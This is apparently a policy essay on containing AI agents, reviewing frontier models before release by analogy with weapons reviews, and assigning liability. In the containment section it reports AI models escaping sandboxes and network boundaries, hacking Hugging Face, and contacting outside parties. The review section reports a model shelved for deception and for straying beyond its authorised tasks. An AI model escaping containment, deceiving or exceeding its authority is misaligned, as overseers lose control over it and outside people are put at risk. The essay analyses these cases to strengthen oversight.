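In AISI's test, open internet access became more dangerous as models became more capable. AISI had judged it an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. The US directive requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. By the same reasoning, a company that replaces the model behind an agent should review all the agent's permissions again, even if the agent's task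 has stayed the same.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It also concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

### OpenAI's September pause

Unlike AISI, which had left its boundary open on purpose, OpenAI believed that its own was closed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the network boundary, and that the kill switch failed. The model gained limited internet access and connected to another organisation's chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

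The gap is more significant because OpenAI had just rebuilt its defences. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer, the company isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and removed standing permissions. In August, about a month before the September escape, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described controls designed so that one compromised component would not, by itself, open a way to the internet.

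OpenAI then set agents to search for other gaps. It had kept connections open for a few ordinary services, such as logging, performance measurement and identity checks. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg, says the agents found that almost all of these services had weaknesses that allowed some restricted internet access. OpenAI has since repaired the software, tightened the network limits and informed its suppliers.

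A network boundary is harder to inspect than the edge of a minefield or a harbour. It consists of settings on many machines, which engineers change for reasons unrelated to containment. A company therefore has to test the boundary by trying to cross it, instead of relying on a diagram, and repeat the test regularly and after every major change.

The earlier Hugging Face incident is a more direct test of whether limits can replace supervision. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI ran the models involved without its usual safeguards because it intended to confine them to a sandbox, a sealed test environment. OpenAI had treated the sandbox as a substitute for other protection, so when the models got out through a software flaw, the safeguards that might have caught them were not in place.

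Software can check whether an agent is still within its limits and alert a person when it is not, so nobody need watch every action. This takes far less human attention than approving each step. The monitoring should be separate from whatever enforces the limits, so that one mistake does not disable both. For the 20 purchasing agents, the bank could report each day's payments to the finance department without relying on the software that enforces the cap.

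### Do tight limits make a general system useless?

People use general-purpose models partly because they cannot say in advance exactly what a task will need. Someone who asks an agent to find out why a machine keeps failing may not know whether the answer is in the manual, the maintenance records or an online forum. If the agent can open only the manual, it may miss the answer. If it has to ask before opening anything else, it may save the user little work.

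Tight limits have drawbacks in both fields. They rule out some of the uses armed forces want autonomous weapons for, such as operating in large numbers or denying an enemy access to a wide area. OpenAI says its stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". AISI also had a good reason for its open internet connection, because a test without internet access may underestimate what a human attacker could do with the same model.

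Some limits restrict an AI system less than they first appear to. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI had announced on 23 October that its frontier models would train without internet access. Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now use a stored copy of the web, so they can still practise finding and reading pages. The manufacturer could similarly give its agent a copy of the maintenance records that the agent could search freely but not alter.

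A broader reply to the objection is that limits can start narrow and widen as evidence accumulates. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume, starting with safety research. It plans to keep blocking internet access until it considers its safeguards sufficient.

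The manufacturer could widen its limits in the same way. Its 20 agents together make 120 purchases an hour, so they complete 3,000 in 25 hours. If all 3,000 were correct, the calculation for clean test records would put the error rate below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The company could then double the number of agents and accept a maximum loss of €24,000 in half an hour instead of €12,000. Changing one limit at a time would be wise, because the company would then know which change to reverse if errors appeared.

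Gathering this evidence takes supervision, because somebody has to check the 3,000 purchases. At one minute each, that takes 50 hours. When limits widen with evidence, people therefore do most of their checking during the trial period and after each change, when it is most useful. The purchases also have to be varied, since 3,000 orders for similar bolts would reveal little about how the agents handle a supplier that has changed its prices or gone bankrupt.

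Whoever wants wider limits should not be the only judge of the evidence for them. A purchasing manager under pressure to cut costs has reasons to find a short trial convincing, and so does an AI company racing its competitors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training based on rewards). Other people could then at least check the written argument. Wider permissions should also expire unless someone renews them, because users complain when limits are too tight but rarely when they are too loose.

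A model that behaves well under narrow limits may not do so once they are lifted. If it has worked for months with only a stored copy of the web, it has had no chance to deceive a maintainer, open an account or post what it finds. A developer could restore live access in stages, first letting the model read live pages without sending anything, then letting it write to test accounts run by the developer's staff, and finally letting it contact strangers. Only the last stage would show how the model treats strangers, and a person should monitor it during that stage.

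## Can legal reviews of new weapons serve as a model for reviewing frontier AI before release?

Before a developer releases an AI model or widens its permissions, somebody has to decide whether it is ready. States make a comparable decision about the weapons they acquire. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges the treaty's parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. This examination, called a weapons review, takes place before soldiers use the weapon in war, so it is an obvious possible model for reviewing frontier AI before release.

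### The steps of a weapons review

The treaty does not set out a review procedure. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) put one together for the Red Cross, based on the treaty's wording and the practice of the few states that had shared their rules.

A state should begin reviewing a possible weapon as soon as it starts studying it, and continue the review during development and before buying or adopting the weapon. A weapon counts as new if it is new to that state, so an army that buys a missile other armies have used for decades must still review it, and cannot simply accept the opinion of the manufacturer or another government. Modifying a weapon can also trigger a review, as can a new treaty that affects a weapon already in the arsenal.

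Article 36 covers "means" and "methods" of warfare as well as weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) argues that states must therefore review software that helps people choose targets, such as Israel's Lavender, even if a person makes the final decision. Software that only maps terrain would not need review. The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so some of its targeting software could go unreviewed.

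The reviewers then gather evidence from engineers, doctors and environmental experts on how accurate the weapon is, how often it fails, how large an area it affects, what wounds it causes and whether it does lasting damage to the environment. Lawand and colleagues recommend that reviewers have the power to order further tests. With AI, good test results may not be enough. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians so well, its compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement".

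With this evidence, the reviewers work through the law in order:

- Does a treaty or customary rule specifically ban or restrict this weapon, as some do for poison gas and blinding lasers?
- If not, would its normal or expected use break a general rule, such as the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on those that cause unnecessary suffering?
- If no existing rule covers it, does it offend against "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience"?

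Lawyers disagree about the last test, which comes from the Martens clause. Lawand and colleagues treat it as a separate ground for rejecting a weapon, but Buchan thinks it only helps interpret other rules.

Reviewers of ordinary weapons usually left it to the commander to apply the rules of distinction and proportionality in a particular attack. The Lieber Institute's *Same but Different* (2024) explains that this no longer works when a weapon chooses its own targets, because its operator may not know when or where it will strike. Reviewers therefore have to consider these rules in advance. If a system designed to attack hostile ships mistakes fishing boats for them in tests, reviewers might require extra identification equipment or a human decision before each attack.

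Some states give the decision to a committee, while others, including Australia, give it to a single senior legal official. If the reviewers find that the law prohibits a weapon, the state should halt its development or purchase. Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions, which the armed forces write into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. Its reviewers could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the conditions in which it performed well.

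### Few known reviews and no inspectors

The treaty has 174 parties, but researchers know of only about 20 states with a review procedure, according to the Lieber Institute. The United States, Israel and Türkiye also review weapons, although they have not joined the treaty. Other states may conduct reviews in secret, but that does little to reassure anyone else.

Parties must share their review procedures with one another on request, but not their findings, which governments often classify. But Lawand and colleagues cite a 2001 presentation by a US Army lawyer, W. Hays Parks, who said that most American review reports were unclassified and available under freedom-of-information law. SIPRI (2017) compiled existing national procedures partly to encourage more transparency.

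No outside body checks whether a review was thorough or its conclusion correct. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) points out that military AI has no agreed international verification system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. National reviews are therefore the main way for a state to show others that it can use its military AI lawfully. Goussac and Liivoja accept that a state may have good reason to keep a particular result secret, but think it should at least disclose how, when and against which standards it conducts reviews.

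### The additional American review

For many autonomous weapons, the United States requires a policy review as well as a legal one. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three before fielding (its entry into operational use). The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for research before development and the Under Secretary for acquisition before fielding.

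Before development, the officials examine the design and the plans. They check, for example, whether the design addresses risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether the planned tests are strict enough for the harm a failure could cause. A preliminary legal review must already be complete.

Before fielding an autonomous weapon, the Department of Defense requires tests under realistic conditions, a completed legal review, and monitoring for changes in the weapon's environment, data or use that could cause failures. Tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That requirement is sensible for any system whose reviewers may have missed a problem.

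The exemptions from the senior review cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons with certain defensive tasks, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in an emergency, but the waiver clause does not mention the separate duty to conduct a legal review, so lawyers should still examine the weapon.

The officials and the members of their advisory working group all belong to the government or the armed forces. They may disagree with the office that wants the weapon, but they are not independent of the Department.

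### When an update needs a new review

A review of an artillery shell remains useful for years because the shell changes little, but companies increasingly supply military AI as a service and may retrain or update it while it is in use, as Goussac and Liivoja note. An update that helps a system recognise tanks at night could also make it more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank, and the original review would not have assessed that increased risk.

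Buchan proposes a new full review after any "material change", which he judges by its effect on what the weapon does. Software that defends a state's own networks would need a new review if it gained the ability to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. Australia's defence department goes further and plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

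The Lieber Institute suggests that a legal adviser near the front could assess small updates that keep a weapon within its approved behaviour. Larger changes require technical documents and specialists that the adviser may not have. Cyber weapons may offer some guidance because their makers also revise them often. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses experience with these weapons to discuss when a learning system should trigger a review.

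Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of ten updates increases the share of fishing boats that a system mistakes for warships by half a percentage point. A reviewer who compares each version with the previous one sees only a minor change each time, but the final version's error rate is five percentage points higher than that of the version the state approved. The US directive avoids this problem by requiring a comparison between a modified weapon and the version that passed the senior review.

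AI companies need the same distinction between material and minor updates to keep the work manageable. If a company updates its model every month and a full review takes six weeks, reviewing every update in full would take 72 weeks of work a year. If only two updates were material and the other ten needed two days of checks each, the total would be about 16 weeks. "Material" should also cover changes outside the model, such as adding a browser tool or removing a safeguard, because they can change what the same model is able to do.

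### What the law requires for frontier models

The laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to assess their own models and report what they find. None of the laws described here requires an official to approve every release.

In the EU, a model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies choose whether to sign it. Those that sign the safety chapter must consider four dangers in particular:

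- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

The developer sets criteria for acceptable risk, tests the model against them, and normally sends a report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The code also generally requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including by requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

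California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When these developers release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but the law does not let it block a release because the model is too dangerous.

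New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows the Californian law, though it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious safety incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the closest equivalent to a weapons reviewer's power to reject a weapon, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

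Under an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the federal government access to powerful models. According to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, the order also directed three agencies to work with willing companies to find and fix software flaws. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

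A White House accord with AI companies followed on 29 September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which summarizes a Semafor report, notes that the accord is nonbinding, but in early December the government and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its central goals. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The auditors are therefore due before the standards they could use to judge a company's controls.

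### What the companies do themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone beyond these laws in one respect by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

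In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators can see much more than someone who tests a finished product from outside, though even full access would not make an opaque model fully understandable. The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because a bank examiner's access and authority come from the law, while METR's access comes from an agreement with the company it examines. An embedded evaluator can publish a warning but cannot order the company to stop.

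OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An argument that a model is safe for research in a closed environment would not show that it is safe for the public. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before releasing it. This resembles the two American approvals of an autonomous weapon, except that the developer makes both decisions.

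Such reviews can stop a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters attributed this explanation to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

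The decision is good evidence that an internal review can stop a product the company wanted to sell. Outsiders can learn much less from it about whether the standards are high enough, because they cannot see how narrowly other models passed.

### Two different questions

| | Weapons review | Frontier model review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Study, development, purchase or adoption of a weapon new to the state | Mainly release; OpenAI also reviews models before staff use |
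| Question asked | Would international law prohibit its normal or expected use in some or all circumstances? | Are the risks acceptable, often by criteria the developer has set? |
| Independence | Officials of the state that wants the weapon | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Power to stop | A finding that the weapon is illegal should end the project | The developer can cancel; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model; evaluators cannot |
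| Publication | No duty to publish findings | Public summaries in California; fuller reports to the AI Office under the EU code |
| Repeat review | After a modification, new evidence or a change in the law | After a substantial modification in California; under the EU code, when the earlier safety argument no longer holds |

A weapon can pass its review if it has some lawful use, provided the state restricts it to such uses. Almost any general-purpose model would pass that test. A model that gives expert help with biological weapons can also summarise contracts, so the test would be almost no help in deciding whether to release it.

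The rule about misuse creates a similar problem. Weapons reviewers consider normal or expected use and need not foresee every abuse. This is reasonable for a rifle that a state will issue to trained soldiers under military discipline. But a frontier model may reach millions of strangers, and one of the main reasons to review it is the harm a few of them could do with it. Its developer also cannot list all the legitimate uses, because other companies will use it to build products that nobody has thought of yet.

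Weapons reviewers also apply rules they did not write. A government may interpret those rules generously, but its lawyers can't drop the ban on poison gas just because a project has become expensive. AI developers largely set their own limits on acceptable risk and can change them. California requires a developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons. This lets outsiders criticize a lowered standard but doesn't stop the developer from lowering it.

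Weapons law leaves some questions about AI open. Goussac and Liivoja argue that reviews can only apply existing law, so they cannot decide how much human involvement the law should require or which military uses of AI should be off limits. The law on frontier AI leaves more open because it has no body of agreed prohibitions comparable to the weapons treaties. Better review procedures would make developers' assessments more careful, but legislators would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable.

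Reviewers would have a more manageable task if they examined a specific release instead of the model in general. Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to hospital staff for summarising records, without internet access, and to anonymous customers for writing and running code. The reviewers could approve the hospital version and reject the other until the developer has better safeguards against cyberattacks.

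### What is worth copying?

Early timing is the easiest part of weapons reviews to adopt for AI. Lawand and colleagues recommend reviewing a weapon from the study stage because a state could otherwise spend years developing one it cannot legally use. An AI company that has spent heavily on training a model is under similar pressure to release it. Before training begins, reviewers can write down which test results would prevent release, even though they cannot know exactly what the model will be able to do, and a written limit is harder to relax quietly later.

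Conditions are also useful because they give reviewers an option between full approval and rejection. A developer could release a model only to verified customers, or without certain tools. But armed forces can order soldiers to follow the conditions on a weapon's use, while an AI company often relies on terms of use that a malicious customer will ignore. Conditions work better when the company enforces them in its own software. They offer little protection if it publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then run and alter a copy.

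The practice of reviewing a weapon again after it is modified is worth copying for AI, with the modified model compared to the approved version. New evidence should also reopen a review, even if the model has not changed. Users may discover a way around a safeguard months after release, and the developer's earlier tests would then be a poor guide to the risk.

Companies that buy AI could adopt the rule that a state buying a weapon must make its own assessment of it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant cannot repeat all of the developer's tests, but it can test the assistant on its own patients' records. A commercial sepsis warning system used in Michigan performed much worse in an independent study than its developer had reported.

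Reviews of frontier AI should not copy the secrecy of weapons reviews. Some details need protection, such as a method for extracting dangerous instructions from a model, but a developer can withhold these and still publish what it tested, what it concluded, who made the decision and which conditions apply. Publication lets other experts notice a missing test, and makes it harder for a company to describe a brief check as a thorough review.

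Self-review is the other weakness of weapons reviews that AI reviews should avoid. States review their own weapons partly because they are unwilling to show their arsenals to rivals, a reason that does not apply when a government regulates a company within its borders. Article 36 (2016), the campaign group named after the treaty provision, has suggested improving weapons reviews by borrowing from other regulatory fields. Its proposals include involving independent bodies in enforcement, making some results public, and reopening reviews automatically when evidence of harm appears. Most of these would be easier to apply to commercial AI than to secret weapons.

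However, an independent reviewer needs technical knowledge, and the companies hold much of it. Goussac and Liivoja describe the same difficulty for states, which must review military AI even though its private makers hold much of the information and expertise. Embedding evaluators in the companies helps with access. A legislator could make these evaluators independent in practice by guaranteeing their access by law, funding them through a levy on all developers, and requiring a company to delay release until a regulator has considered any serious objection. A delay disadvantages users as well as the company, so the regulator should have a deadline. Approval would not settle who is liable if the model later causes harm.

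### Models at work before release

A review just before release comes too late for some risks. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and another of its models got out of a restricted training environment in September, during the company's own research. Developers may also use a model to write code or run experiments long before customers see it.

California's law covers part of this period. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. Companies that sign the EU code must also assess risks during development, but the deadline for their main report to the AI Office depends on when the model goes on the market. A developer that uses a model only internally may never have to submit that report.

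Militaries test new weapons before approving them for operational use. This works fairly well when soldiers test a missile on a guarded range with a known boundary. An AI test with an open internet connection has no such boundary, as the UK's AI Security Institute found when agents contacted real people during its cybersecurity exercise. The first serious review of a model that can use tools should therefore take place before testing with those tools begins.

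That review could be fairly narrow. The reviewers would need to know which outside systems the model could reach, who would watch it, and how quickly they could stop it. Before employees use the model for ordinary work, the reviewers would also need to consider other risks, such as whether it could alter the software that monitors it or gain access to customers' data. These risks remain if the company shelves the release but employees keep using the model.

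Buchan expects a weapon's final review to be shorter if the weapon has already passed a thorough review during development. Likewise, an AI developer that had reviewed its model before testing it and letting staff use it could spend most of its release review on what release would change, especially how customers it does not know would behave.

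## Who answers when developers, deployers and users each played a part?

A model that passes every review can still cause harm in use. By then, one company has trained the model, another has built a product on it, a third has deployed the product, and an employee has given it a task. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone is to blame in such cases, and courts and legislators have to decide who pays for the harm.

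### The responsibility gap and the main reply to it

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible, in the traditional way, for some of the harm they cause.

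Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong people, and they did not control what it learned later. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose this target and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

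The main reply is that many people share the responsibility. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in 1980 when writing about public officials. It arises without AI, as it did in 1987 when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer in charge of loading had not made sure they were shut, and managers had dismissed requests for a warning light on the bridge. An inquiry found fault at every level, but the company's manslaughter prosecution collapsed because English law then allowed a company to be convicted only if one senior person was guilty of the crime.

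The reply also argues that people can be responsible for outcomes they could not predict in detail. Someone who unleashes a dog that has bitten before doesn't know whom it will bite, but is responsible for taking the risk. Likewise, a commander who launches a weapon without knowing how it will behave has made a choice that others can criticise.

This leaves cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the system still did harm. Baum and colleagues propose "strict moral answerability" for people who set an AI agent's goals and limits. These people owe an explanation to those affected even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Owing an explanation is different from deserving blame or having to pay, so even when nobody is to blame, somebody may still have to explain what happened and somebody may have to compensate the victim.

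### The moral crumple zone

People rarely share blame in proportion to their control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the usual pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators thought a valve was closed when it was stuck open. A light on their panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it.

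A 2018 crash in Arizona is a harder case, because the operator was clearly at fault. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and done too little to counter the complacency that sets in when people watch automation. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

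Vasquez deserved some of the blame, and a rule that excused every inattentive operator would give operators less reason to pay attention. But experiments had long shown that attention fades when a machine is nearly always right, so the company could foresee her lapse better than she could.

### Who answers under military law

Armed forces have an advantage over most groups of companies because ranks and orders already establish who is in charge of whom. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to a conflict is also responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. It must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it, even if nobody has identified the soldier at fault.

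Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a commander answers for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander:

- knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them; and
- failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them investigated.

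This rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it depends on a subordinate's crime, and a weapon cannot commit one. If a machine misidentifies a school as a barracks and no soldier intended to attack civilians, a prosecutor would have to examine the commander's own decision to use the weapon. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness, so an honest mistake will rarely be a war crime.

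Military discipline covers some of the remaining cases. In the United States, those who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon must use appropriate care, and superiors can punish carelessness that is not a crime. After an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime. It found that they had not known the building was a hospital.

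Developers and suppliers largely stand outside this structure. A commander cannot discipline a software company's engineers, and American courts have protected military suppliers from many claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. After the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of the dead sued the government and the companies behind the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims because the deaths arose from combat, so the suppliers never had to defend their design at trial. The United States later paid compensation without admitting liability.

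### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over Claude's safeguards tested how much say a supplier should have over the use of its model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

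Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI in mind, so a lawful use could still do harm. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's limits on these uses reflected its knowledge of how its models fail, and that it was not questioning the military's expertise in running operations.

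Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but would not give a supplier a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also argued that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty commanders face if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. A democratic argument also supports the government's position, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

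Neither side had everything it needed to answer for the results alone. Anthropic knew more than the military about how Claude fails, but its limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract. It could not see the military's prompts, enforce the limits by technical means, or alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June 2026 that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. A supplier in this position cannot answer for a particular attack, but it can still answer for how it trained and tested the model and what it told its customer.

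The Pentagon controlled how the models were used and could test each one before approving it, but it depended on Anthropic for much of what it knew about how they were made. It could have taken Anthropic's warning seriously without giving the company a veto. If a supplier states in writing that a model is unreliable for a certain task, and a named official decides to use it anyway, investigators can later establish who knew about the risk and who accepted it. A clause permitting "any lawful use" does not create such a record by itself.

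The two sides went to court instead. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two statutes.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused the statute on supply chain risks. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were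 "very close" to a deal. She granted a permanent injunction that leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute, by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. AI's opacity seems to have helped the government. At the hearing in May, one judge in the majority called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

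The courts' findings are easier to reconcile than their results. Anthropic cannot change a model the military already runs, but it decides how to train the next one. The risk from that control over training depends partly on whether the Pentagon's own tests would reveal a hidden restriction.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

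In his June memorandum, NSPM-11, the president told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to temporary waivers. He also placed accountability with commanders and agency heads. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memorandum is right to emphasize human accountability but doubts that everyone will trust this administration to apply it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, writes in the same piece that the memorandum leaves open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress may set limits on use, and he would give that power to Congress.

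The accountability clause is also narrow. In the White House text, commanders and agency heads answer for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The clause does not mention mistaken targets, so responsibility for those still falls under ordinary military law. The memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights and privacy "lip service".

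### The civilian chain in Europe

Civilian companies have contracts with one another instead of a chain of command. In the EU, the parties are, in order, the model provider, the system provider, the deployer and the deployer's employees. One company can hold two of these positions. Nannini and colleagues explain that a law firm that builds its own agent on somebody else's model is both the system provider and the deployer.

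Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on one that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies one that remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that turns a general office chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would therefore take on a provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Providers of high-risk systems must also agree in writing with their suppliers on information and technical access, except for some open-source components.

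These duties help regulators find a responsible company, but they do not compensate anyone. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants who have to prove fault must still rely mainly on national law.

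The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If a faulty component made the whole product defective, the component's maker may also be liable, which could include the developer of a model inside another company's product. The claimant can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the liable companies then divide the cost among themselves.

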